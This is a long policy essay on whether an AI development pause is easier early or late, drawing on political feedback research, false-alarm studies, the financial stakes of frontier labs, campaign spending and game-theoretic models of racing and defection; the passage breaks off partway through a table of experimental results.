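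Grace claims only that her answers are at least as likely to be true as the views they oppose. Her answer about credit needs a distinction that a commenter pointed out. People who say "we can only pause for a few months" usually mean one company or country that is a few months ahead of its rivals. That lead is limited, and *Pause For Thought* notes that OpenAI and an earlier DeepMind promised to use theirs for safety work when the time was right. A pause by one developer therefore does use up something limited. An international pause uses up nobody's lead, so the only remaining question is whether it uses up political support or builds it.

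Another reader disagreed, saying the main obstacle is that few people believe AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, and that this is changing quickly without a pause. The same reader agreed that creating the machinery for a pause would make later pauses easier, but thought this would be mostly true even if the first pause were never enacted. Polls show that people dislike the pace of AI, but they don't show that voters give the issue low priority because they feel powerless.

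### The Covid comparison

One of Grace's readers doubted that doing something once makes it easier to do again, and gave Covid as an example. After the political fights over pandemic measures, this reader wasn't sure we are as prepared for a pandemic as we were in 2020.

Others replied that lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, whereas an AI pause would be abstract to nearly everyone. They also pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up vaccine development, as a model for next time, and said that people would respond to a visibly deadlier virus whatever they thought of the last response. The sceptic accepted that scientific knowledge had improved, but thought that opponents of the measures had also had years to organise. On this view, whether a first attempt helps depends on whether people agree, during it and afterwards, that it was effective and fair.

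Covid seems to have raised governments' ability to act and lowered the public's willingness, so each model explains part of what happened. Few people would feel the effects of an AI pause, so it would probably reduce willingness less, but few people would have much reason to defend it.

During the pandemic, *Diagnostic tool or screening programme* made an argument similar to the view that an early pause uses up political support. If officials ask people who feel well to isolate while infection is rare, those people may be less willing to isolate when it is common. It proposed telling people honestly that they might be uninfected and might have to isolate again. This was a prediction, and the paper had no data on whether compliance fell.

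### How a pause could backfire politically

Nora Belrose expects the question of when to lift a pause to become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. She also expects companies to exploit loopholes in the legal definition of a "frontier" model, and participating countries to disagree about when to end the pause. A pause like that would impose a heavy burden and prevent little, which would make it harder to win political support for another.

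One of Grace's commenters had a similar worry about pausing while the immediate risk is low. If China caught up, or if industry could fairly say that the pause had done little for safety, governments might be less willing to try again. This commenter thought an early pause was about equally likely to help or hurt a later one. Another commenter feared that a pause would last too long, because an agency that exists to prevent a technology has no incentive ever to allow it. This critic in effect accepts that an early pause builds political support, but thinks it would build too much. Both outcomes are possible, but the more likely a pause is to lose credibility, the less likely it is to become permanent.

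Campaigning for a pause has risks even if none follows. An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab argued in the 2023 debate that public pressure could make AI risk so controversial that governments deadlock over measures they would otherwise have passed quietly.

### What policies do to their own support

Political scientists call the effect of a policy on later politics "policy feedback". Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, argued that policies have this effect mainly by giving political actors resources and incentives, and by giving them information and cues that affect how they interpret politics.

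Theda Skocpol's history *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992) traces the pensions paid to Union veterans after the American Civil War. The Bureau of Pensions grew into one of the largest federal agencies. The programme also built political support for itself, because more generous pensions attracted members to the main veterans' organisation, which then lobbied harder for pensions. But the programme's links to party patronage later weakened support for a wider system of old-age pensions.

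Feedback can also change direction. Skogstad's 2017 study found that farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups at first supported European biofuels policy. Once people understood its effects on land use and food prices, part of the coalition turned against it, and the EU reduced its support for biofuels without ending it. *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), by Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, compared decades of opinion polls with government spending in the United States, Britain and Canada, and found that the public often behaves like a thermostat: when government does more, fewer people want it to do more still.

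These findings apply only in part to an AI pause. Pensioners receive money every month and know where it comes from, whereas a pause pays almost nobody and costs a few rich companies a great deal. The resource and incentive effects that Pierson describes would mostly strengthen the pause's opponents, although the inspectors and auditors it employed would have a reason to support it. Grace's argument relies on the effect of information, which is harder to predict. A six-month pause might also end before it built any constituency. The research is more encouraging for a permanent agency with modest powers than for a short, dramatic halt.

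AI policy already has one example of new institutions forming without a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) traces how expert warnings in 2023 led to a global summit and then to an international network of AI safety institutes. The British institute later produced some of the clearest evidence of 2026. But these institutes mainly test models, and companies can refuse to submit them, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1.

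### False alarms and warning fatigue

People who say an uneventful pause would discredit the next one are treating the pause as a false alarm. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers in most workplaces where safety matters set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. Most alarms are then false, and operators respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the "cry wolf" phenomenon.

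Experiments don't always find that people comply less as false alarms become more common, though. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* tested sound warnings with moving road scenes. Once the warnings included false alarms, participants ignored them whether their overall reliability was high or low. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied about equally at different false-alarm rates. In one of them, drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system coped better when it missed a hazard.

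Field studies are also divided. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas with a higher share of false warnings. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. By contrast, *Crying Wolf* (Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, 1998) surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether they evacuated.

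Volcanic evacuations are a closer comparison because a single one can be long and expensive. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that later assessments found the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe to be justified, although the feared eruption never came. Failures to warn, as at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985, drew lasting criticism. The article also reports evidence that officials can keep their credibility if they are open about uncertainty.

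Warning fatigue applies less well to a pause. *Reconceiving Domestic Burning Controls* describes it as a response to many irrelevant or repeated alerts over a long period. A pause is one event, so the constant warnings before it are more likely to tire people out than the pause itself.

A pause differs from a volcano evacuation because it stops the training run that might have shown the danger. An evacuation doesn't stop the eruption, so everyone eventually learns whether the alarm was true. A pause that prevented a catastrophe could look the same from outside as one that prevented nothing, and people would probably judge both by the losses they caused. Similarly, when few computers failed on 1 January 2000, many people decided that the millennium bug repairs had been unnecessary. A government would therefore do better to present a pause as a response to higher risk than as a prediction of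 disaster.

### Whether will or cost grows faster

The main argument for expecting longer pauses later came from the same anonymous lab researcher, who wanted a pause to begin only when models reached a set level of danger. The researcher argued, while "very uncertain", that if the will to pause grows with the evidence, later pauses should last longer.

A commenter replied that the length of a pause depends on how much people think they lose by pausing for another month, relative to the risk they think they run by not pausing. The commenter expected both to rise and didn't know which would rise faster, but wouldn't have been surprised if the perceived loss rose sharply. In the commenter's example, a fivefold scale-up of AI might automate another 1% to 7% of a country's economy, so even a month's delay would cost a great deal. The researcher answered that fear of risk usually influences policy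 more than lost growth does, citing the Covid lockdowns, but was more worried that governments would come to see AI as essential to national security.

In *Pausing AI at Human Level Seems Harder Than Pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) agrees with the commenter about cost but adds that if AI takes people's jobs, public anger might outweigh the economic temptation to continue. The same capability would then increase both the anger and the temptation.

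The researcher's view would be favoured if more voters chose a ban when pollsters also offered them safety standards (only 21% did in June 2026), or if governments kept an expensive restriction in force long after the incident behind it had left the news. If alarm rose in the polls while each new bill had more exemptions and a shorter duration than the last, the commenter would look right.

The evidence so far is mixed. After the Hugging Face hack and other incidents, *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* called a pause or slowdown "pretty likely", and the executives' change of position in September also suggests that political will responds to events. But no government has yet had to sustain a costly pause. *GPS-Bench* (2026) scored eleven real AI measures on public concern and cost to industry. All three measures with high concern and low cost became policy, while four of the five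 that experts favoured but that had high costs and little public attention failed. A late pause would probably combine high concern with a very high cost, so neither group is a good guide to it, and eleven measures is a very small sample.

### Why stopping at the last moment is unrealistic

Even if political will grows faster than the cost of pausing, governments need time to turn it into enforcement. One of Grace's commenters thought the likely sequence was that supporters win over policymakers, specialists work out details such as how to track chips, and governments negotiate, fail and negotiate again before agreeing to start two years later. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons would grow about tenfold during one year of delay and a hundredfold during two. A pause would therefore begin with models far more capable than the ones that prompted it.

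Strong political will shortens this process but doesn't remove it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates how long monitoring tools would take to design and introduce, assuming political will comparable to that behind the US response to the September 11 attacks. Even then, technical research takes most of the time. Methods that need new chips take even longer, because those chips must first become a significant share of all computing power. The paper describes its assumptions as very optimistic.

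Nobody knows when the last moment is, either. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. This uncertainty also makes cooperation harder. In the experiment in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups contributed money to avert a catastrophe without knowing how much they needed. The amount could be anything from nothing to everything they had, and a warning partway through narrowed the range. The researchers suspected that the warning would have helped more if the players had started out less uncertain. Governments trying to locate a danger line for AI would start out very uncertain.

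A late pause is also harder to enforce. Peter Barnett explains that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on large data centres until a dangerous model exists, but after that they have to worry about small clusters too. No known method lets a state prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy of a model.

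Some of Grace's readers thought the US government could impose a crude pause quickly by telling the big American labs to halt and working out the details later, which one of them guessed would achieve about 80% of the effect. They pointed to the controls the government had recently placed on Anthropic's Fable model. Others replied that those controls limited who could use a model and didn't stop anyone from developing the next one. A domestic order could probably stop the largest training runs within days, but it wouldn't cover foreign developers, and American companies would lose some of their lead while diplomats negotiated.

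Governments can prepare without pausing. Peter Barnett recommends that they track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring tools and require companies to report what their models can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly describes starting with less demanding measures and adding stronger ones as political will increases. These steps would let governments enforce a pause sooner after deciding on one, without asking the public to accept a halt before it sees the need. But they wouldn't prove that a government can stop AI development, and Grace expects a first pause to change people's minds by proving this.

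## How money at stake raises the price of a later pause

If governments had halted frontier training in 2020, investors would have missed profits that few of them were counting on. A halt in 2027 would cut the price of shares people already own and leave companies paying for data centres they might not need. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people generally weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. A loss is also easier to campaign on than a missed profit, because the people who suffer it know who they are and how much they lost.

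### The sums in 2026

Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, as Van Nieuwerburgh reports in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). They are projected to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. They increasingly cover the difference by borrowing, or by leasing data centres from developers who borrow.

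The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Bonds are a small part of their potential exposure, which the Bank estimates at slightly more than $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

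Anthropic's IPO in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company set aside up to 20% of the shares for small investors, as Revell notes in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026), so a pause that sank the share price would now hurt some ordinary voters as well as venture capital funds.

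The effect on the whole US economy is small relative to these sums. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying stock-market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%.

### Who would bear the loss

Shareholders would lose money first, followed by the industry's lenders, which Van Nieuwerburgh says include banks, private credit funds and buyers of bundled data-centre debt. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra data-centre spending goes on imports, so much of the suppliers' loss would fall outside the United States. Customers would keep their current models but wait longer for better ones. Regions with data centres would lose construction work and some expected tax revenue, and national governments would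 collect less tax on profits and share gains.

A pause might help home buyers and factory builders a little. The Bank of England thinks AI borrowing may be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which makes loans more expensive for governments, households and other businesses. Furman notes that US spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell 13% over the past year. But hardly any home buyers or factory builders would connect a cheaper loan with AI policy, so they are unlikely to campaign for a pause.

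### What a halt to training would leave alone

A halt to new training wouldn't stop companies from selling the models they already have. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11% (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Sales could therefore keep growing for some time without better models. Developers would also save the cost of the next training run. If they all stopped together, their current models would take longer to become outdated.

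Shareholders have paid for much more than current sales, though. Anthropic's value passed $2 trillion at one point on its first day of trading, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026). That is about 30 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate and about 270 times its adjusted operating profit. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan built on recursive self-improvement, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. He puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand before the IPO. So the share price could collapse during a training halt even if no customers left.

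Furman's model gives a rough upper limit on the ordinary economic damage from a pause. If the data-centre boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is far from a recession. A training halt alone would probably reduce growth by less, since companies also need data centres to run existing models.

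The estimate comes from a single model, and it could be too low if falling share prices set off a chain of defaults. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says stress is increasingly likely to spread from one area to another. It also warns that more capable AI agents are making cyberattacks and operational failures a bigger threat to the financial system. A central bank therefore has financial reasons to worry about both pausing and not pausing.

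The later a pause comes, the more it would cost. Furman calculates that if data-centre spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, the buildout alone will be adding about 0.7% to output by the end of 2028, more than twice its effect today. The United States could still afford to lose that much, but a few companies and their investors would bear most of the loss, and they are well placed to resist a pause politically.

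### Election spending

The AI industry began organising early for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, much of it from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a network that favours safeguards.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge's analysis of campaign records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. He lost his congressional primary in June, but said the spending had drawn attention to AI. Because the $21.3 million includes money spent both for and against him, we can't tell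 from it how much the industry's opposition contributed to his defeat.

Leading the Future then held back, spending $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October with $34 million still in cash. Sledge attributes the change of tactics to a backlash from voters of both parties. The industry's candidates did badly in November, and Stan quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

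Cryptocurrency firms, which pioneered this kind of spending, did better in primaries than in general elections. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive primaries backed winners. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, lost three of its four competitive general-election races. If the same holds for AI, legislators in safe seats have the most to fear from the industry, because their primary is the only election they could lose. White also argues that crypto groups get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the November defeats have weakened that fear.

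The AI industry could try much harder to win political fights than it has so far. White counts $250 million from crypto and AI super PACs, but $170 million of that is from crypto, which leaves roughly $80 million from AI. The five big technology companies spend more than that on capital projects in an hour. Congress wasn't close to passing a pause in 2026, and companies that faced a real prospect of one could easily spend ten times as much.

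### What a listed company owes its shareholders

A stock-market listing doesn't legally prevent Anthropic from pausing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Delaware law requires such a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. The board could therefore give up profit for safety. But experts in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the structure leaves the board wide leeway, so it could also decide that continuing serves humanity best.

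Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that safety assessments might lead it to delay or withhold a model, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Shareholders who bought after these warnings would probably have a weak case against the company if it later did either.

An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. Someone who bought a few shares because of the company's mission can therefore do very little to make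 it pause.

Commercial pressure can force a board to reverse a decision even when the law is on the board's side. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within days after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). OpenAI wasn't publicly listed, and its board answered to a nonprofit with no duty to maximise anyone's returns. Sharma therefore suggests that boards work out in advance how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer contracts and staff pay.

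Going public probably matters more because of such expectations than because of legal duties. In September, Altman called a listing "ill-advised", according to Randall's *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (2026), while Anthropic went ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that Dario Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". A more charitable reading is that a company can't slow the field alone and needs money to stay in it. Either way, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

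### Why a pause at human level could be harder

People who want a pause as soon as possible argue that the temptation to continue and the lobbying against a pause will be much stronger once AI reaches human level. They add that an AI that can speed up safety work could also speed up capabilities work, probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. And if one person with a good model can do what used to take a team of PhDs, governments will find it harder to catch secret projects.

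They also doubt that a leading developer would judge the risk fairly. Pausing would certainly cost it profits, while continuing might cause a catastrophe that a less careful rival could cause anyway. Everyone in the company would have a reason to believe the danger was small. Human-level AI could also change society so much that plans made years earlier no longer made sense.

The argument about profit is weaker than it looks, because the temptation to break a pause depends on what the next model would add, not on what AI already earns. A company selling human-level AI could keep selling it during a pause, and the market leader might welcome one that kept its rivals behind. The rivals would object, as would investors who had paid for further growth. Profit also hasn't stopped companies from supporting a collective slowdown. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*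 (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the idea in June, days after filing confidentially to go public, on condition that its competitors agreed and somebody could enforce it.

### Whether job losses would outweigh profits

Supporters of the human-level argument concede that anger over lost jobs might create more support for a pause than profits create resistance. So far, though, there has been little such job loss. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis by June 2026, found that AI's effects on the labour market "appear small and somewhat mixed". Furman estimates that the investment and stock-market boom has lowered US unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. For now, a pause could eliminate more jobs than it saved. The people who lost those jobs would know why, whereas someone who isn't hired because a firm uses AI may never find out.

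Even large job losses might lead people to demand something other than a pause. A training halt costs companies fairly little because they can keep selling existing models, but those models would be the ones replacing workers. Someone who has lost a job to AI gains more from limits on its use, or from generous unemployment benefits, than from a halt to the next training run. Anger about jobs would increase support for a pause mainly if people who still had work expected the next model to replace them.

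It might also come too late. Most firms are slow to adopt AI, while its developers use it heavily, so AI could be doing most AI research before it causes widespread unemployment.

Data centres are better evidence that opposition can grow despite the money at stake. Collyns notes in *Data Centers* (2026) that investment in them is boosting the economy, yet according to Chow, anger about them helped Democrats win in November. But a developer could remove many of the residents' objections, such as noise and electricity demand, by paying for its own power supply and building further from homes.

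Local refusals could still slow frontier AI if there were enough of them. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that suitable sites and reliable power now matter as much to AI's expansion as better models and chips. Developers would probably respond by offering communities more money or building abroad, which would make training more expensive without stopping it.

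## When a country or company gains by breaking a pause

A company that has agreed to a pause could run a forbidden training job in a data centre nobody inspects. A state could openly leave the agreement and continue developing AI. Both are defection, and the pessimistic argument about late pauses assumes that defection grows more tempting as AI improves, until no agreement can hold. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a good way to check this assumption because anyone building a model has to specify what a defector expects to gain and lose.

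### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a small example with two countries that can each pause or race. Each has ordinary wealth worth 1, and they compete for a strategic prize worth 4. A country that races alone takes the whole prize. If both pause or both race, each gets half. A catastrophe would destroy everything for both, and its chance is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. All these figures are illustrative. They give the following payoffs, with country A's first in each cell:

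| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A gets more by racing whether B pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or races (1.0 rather than 0.6). B is in the same position, so both race and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Now suppose both countries believe that the chance of catastrophe is 40% if one races and 50% if both do. With everything else unchanged, the payoffs become:

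| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| **A races** | 2.2, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can catch a hare alone. A now does better by pausing if B pauses, but it still does better by racing if B races. A pause can last as long as each side trusts the other, but suspicion alone can end it. If the countries put the chance of catastrophe at 70% when both race, each would do better by pausing even if its rival raced.

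The two tables differ only in how dangerous AI is believed to be, with the same prize and costs in both. So people who disagree about which game the AI race resembles are partly disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the familiar argument "if we don't build it, China will" has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is the better choice whatever the other side does. The post says this is not true of AI.

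Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race makes both war between great powers and loss of control over AI more likely. They call this situation a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, combine the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt in a single model, in which states' beliefs about costs and timelines matter.

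### When defection pays

Consider one side deciding whether to break a pause. Defecting raises its chance of winning the race by Δp, and winning is worth *V* more to it than not winning. Defecting also raises the risk of catastrophe by Δr, and a catastrophe would cost it *L*. Everything else is the same whichever it chooses, so it defects if

Δp × *V* > Δr × *L*

Suppose Δp is 0.2, *V* is 100 and *L* is 1,000. The expected gain from defecting is 20, and each percentage point of added risk brings an expected loss of 10. The side defects unless it believes defecting adds more than 2 percentage points of risk. If *V* triples to 300, the expected gain rises to 60 and the threshold to 6 percentage points.

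The added risk also depends on what the rival is doing. Suppose a government thinks that breaking a pause its rival is keeping would add 5 points of risk, but joining a race already under way would add only 1, because most of the danger would be there anyway. If it will accept up to 2 points of added risk for the prize, it keeps the pause when its rival does and races when its rival races, which is a stag hunt. If it will accept up to 6, it races in both cases, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Tripling the prize can therefore turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma even if nobody's view of the danger changes.

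The formula treats winning and catastrophe as separate, even though a catastrophe would destroy the winner's prize. This matters little when the risks are small. *V* is also hard to estimate for a state, because it includes the value the state places on avoiding domination by a rival.

### Whether late pauses must fail

Late pauses are bound to fail only if the left side of the inequality always outgrows the right, which the formula doesn't guarantee. Stronger evidence raises people's estimate of the risk they would be adding, while higher stakes raise *V*. The outcome depends on which rises by the larger factor.

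Suppose a company believes early on that defecting would add 1 point of risk. With *V* at 100, it defects. By the time *V* has tripled, alarming evidence has raised the company's estimate to 8 points, and it keeps the pause. If the evidence had raised the estimate only to 4 points, the company would have defected, even though that is four times its earlier estimate.

So far the stakes have probably moved faster for the US government, though perhaps not for the company heads who called for a slowdown in September. Δp may also rise, because if AI does most AI research, a few months of secret work could produce a much bigger lead than it would today.

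Both sides also have to accept the evidence. Suppose a government will keep to a pause only if it believes the added risk is above 6 points, and one government puts that risk at 8 points while the other puts it at 4. The less worried government defects, and the more worried one may then decide that its own restraint achieves nothing. Because the pause depends on the less worried government, test results that both sides trust would do more to sustain it than frightening results that only one has seen.

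*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* estimates how bad a catastrophe must seem before states would hold back. In its model, two states either race, accepting a 15% chance of catastrophe if they win, or pause. The cost of catastrophe, *C*, is a multiple of the value of winning safely. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part, its formulas give three ranges:

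| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Stag hunt |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever the other does |

The lower limit is low enough that a government that thought extinction only twice as bad as victory was good would be in a stag hunt. But if racing carries a 5% risk, the same formulas raise the limit to about 2.9, so governments that agree about the stakes can still disagree about whether they are in a stag hunt if they estimate the risk differently. When one state is well ahead, the model allows another outcome, in which the leader pauses and the other state races, hoping to overtake it.

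In the model, both states see the same danger and choose only once. If they chose repeatedly, each could respond to the other's behaviour, and a government might pause and then restart when further safety work no longer seemed worth the delay.

### Races in which caution costs speed

Other models cover the case where no agreement exists. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and the team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*.

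A team gets a payoff of 1 for winning safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* equals 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

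*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. Safety therefore falls as teams multiply or become more hostile. For μ = 1.5, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
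| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Leading companies now know far more about their own progress and, through public tests, about each other's. If the model is right, this knowledge has made the race more dangerous.

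*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to that model, in which the top score always wins. "Decisiveness" is how reliably a small lead turns into victory. When it is low, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so states stay careful. The researchers expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and higher near the end.

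The atomic bomb is their main example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take to build. It raised spending on the project to 0.4% of national output in 1944, and went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

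Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that openness can make a race safer. States that learn they are far apart in a race compete less, while those that learn they are close cut more corners. In their main simulation, openness is safer than secrecy unless decisiveness is high. They think secrecy made the missile race of the late 1950s worse. The Soviet Union boasted about missiles it didn't have, and the United States, believing it was behind, built quickly. When the United States discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

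These results partly support the pessimists, because a late pause would come when decisiveness is high and a small violation might determine who wins the race. The models describe what a pause would have to prevent, but neither includes an agreement that anyone could break, so they can't be used to estimate how long a pause would last.

### An agreement built into the chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips with a built-in security processor that could prove what a chip had been used for, or block forbidden work. It then models when two rival powers would keep to an agreement that relied on such chips.

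They set the value of mutual cooperation at 1. Winning a race without catastrophe is worth *U*(*W*), and losing it is worth 0, the same as catastrophe. Once one side detects a violation, it abandons the agreement and both race. *P*(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *P*(*W*|*D*) is the chance that the side that defects first goes on to win. The agreement is stable if

*U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W*|*D*) < 1

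In the paper's worked example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. If inspectors caught a violation immediately, the two sides would start the race even and the defector's chance would be about 50%, so the agreement can hold despite some delay in detection.

The limit is much lower if the prize is larger. When winning is worth 2, it falls to 56%, and even a small head start could make defection worthwhile. Raising the chance of catastrophe to a third brings the limit back to 75%. Like the simpler condition, this one depends on whether fear of catastrophe rises enough to offset a larger prize.

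If the chance of catastrophe is high enough, even a side certain to win does not benefit from defecting. Aarne and Petrie give this cutoff as 1/*U*(*W*), where *U*(*W*) is the value of winning, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/*U*(*W*). If winning is worth 1.5, the correction lowers the cutoff from 67% to 33%, which makes agreements look more stable.

The inequality also shows who might refuse to join. A country that already has an 80% chance of winning would stay out in the worked example, but it would join if it put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, because the limit would then be 83%. The weaker country could also offer concessions that made cooperation worth more to the stronger one.

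The risks also depend on the type of chip. If the chips only report violations, each side still has a large stock of unrestricted computing power and could start racing very fast if the pause collapsed. Chips that block forbidden work prevent this, but a side that found a flaw in them could build a big lead while its rival was still bound by the rules.

Assuming that losing is as bad as catastrophe makes these agreements look more stable than they are. Most governments would prefer defeat by a human rival to extinction, so a failed attempt to cheat would be less bad for them than it is in the model.

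### When nobody knows where the danger begins

An early pause has a different problem. When the location of the danger is uncertain, Δr can be so small for each step that both sides keep going. Suppose development proceeds in small steps and a catastrophe is equally likely to lie at any of the next 100. One more step then adds about 1 point of risk, which is below the 2-point bar, so each side takes it. If both sides knew that the danger lay within the next ten steps, one step would add about 10 points and both would stop.

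Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea with 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on chips for a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each player, but if the group fell short of a threshold, everyone lost a much larger sum. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then contributed. Each version of the game had ten groups:

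| What the players knew | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15 | 151 chips | 8 of 10 |
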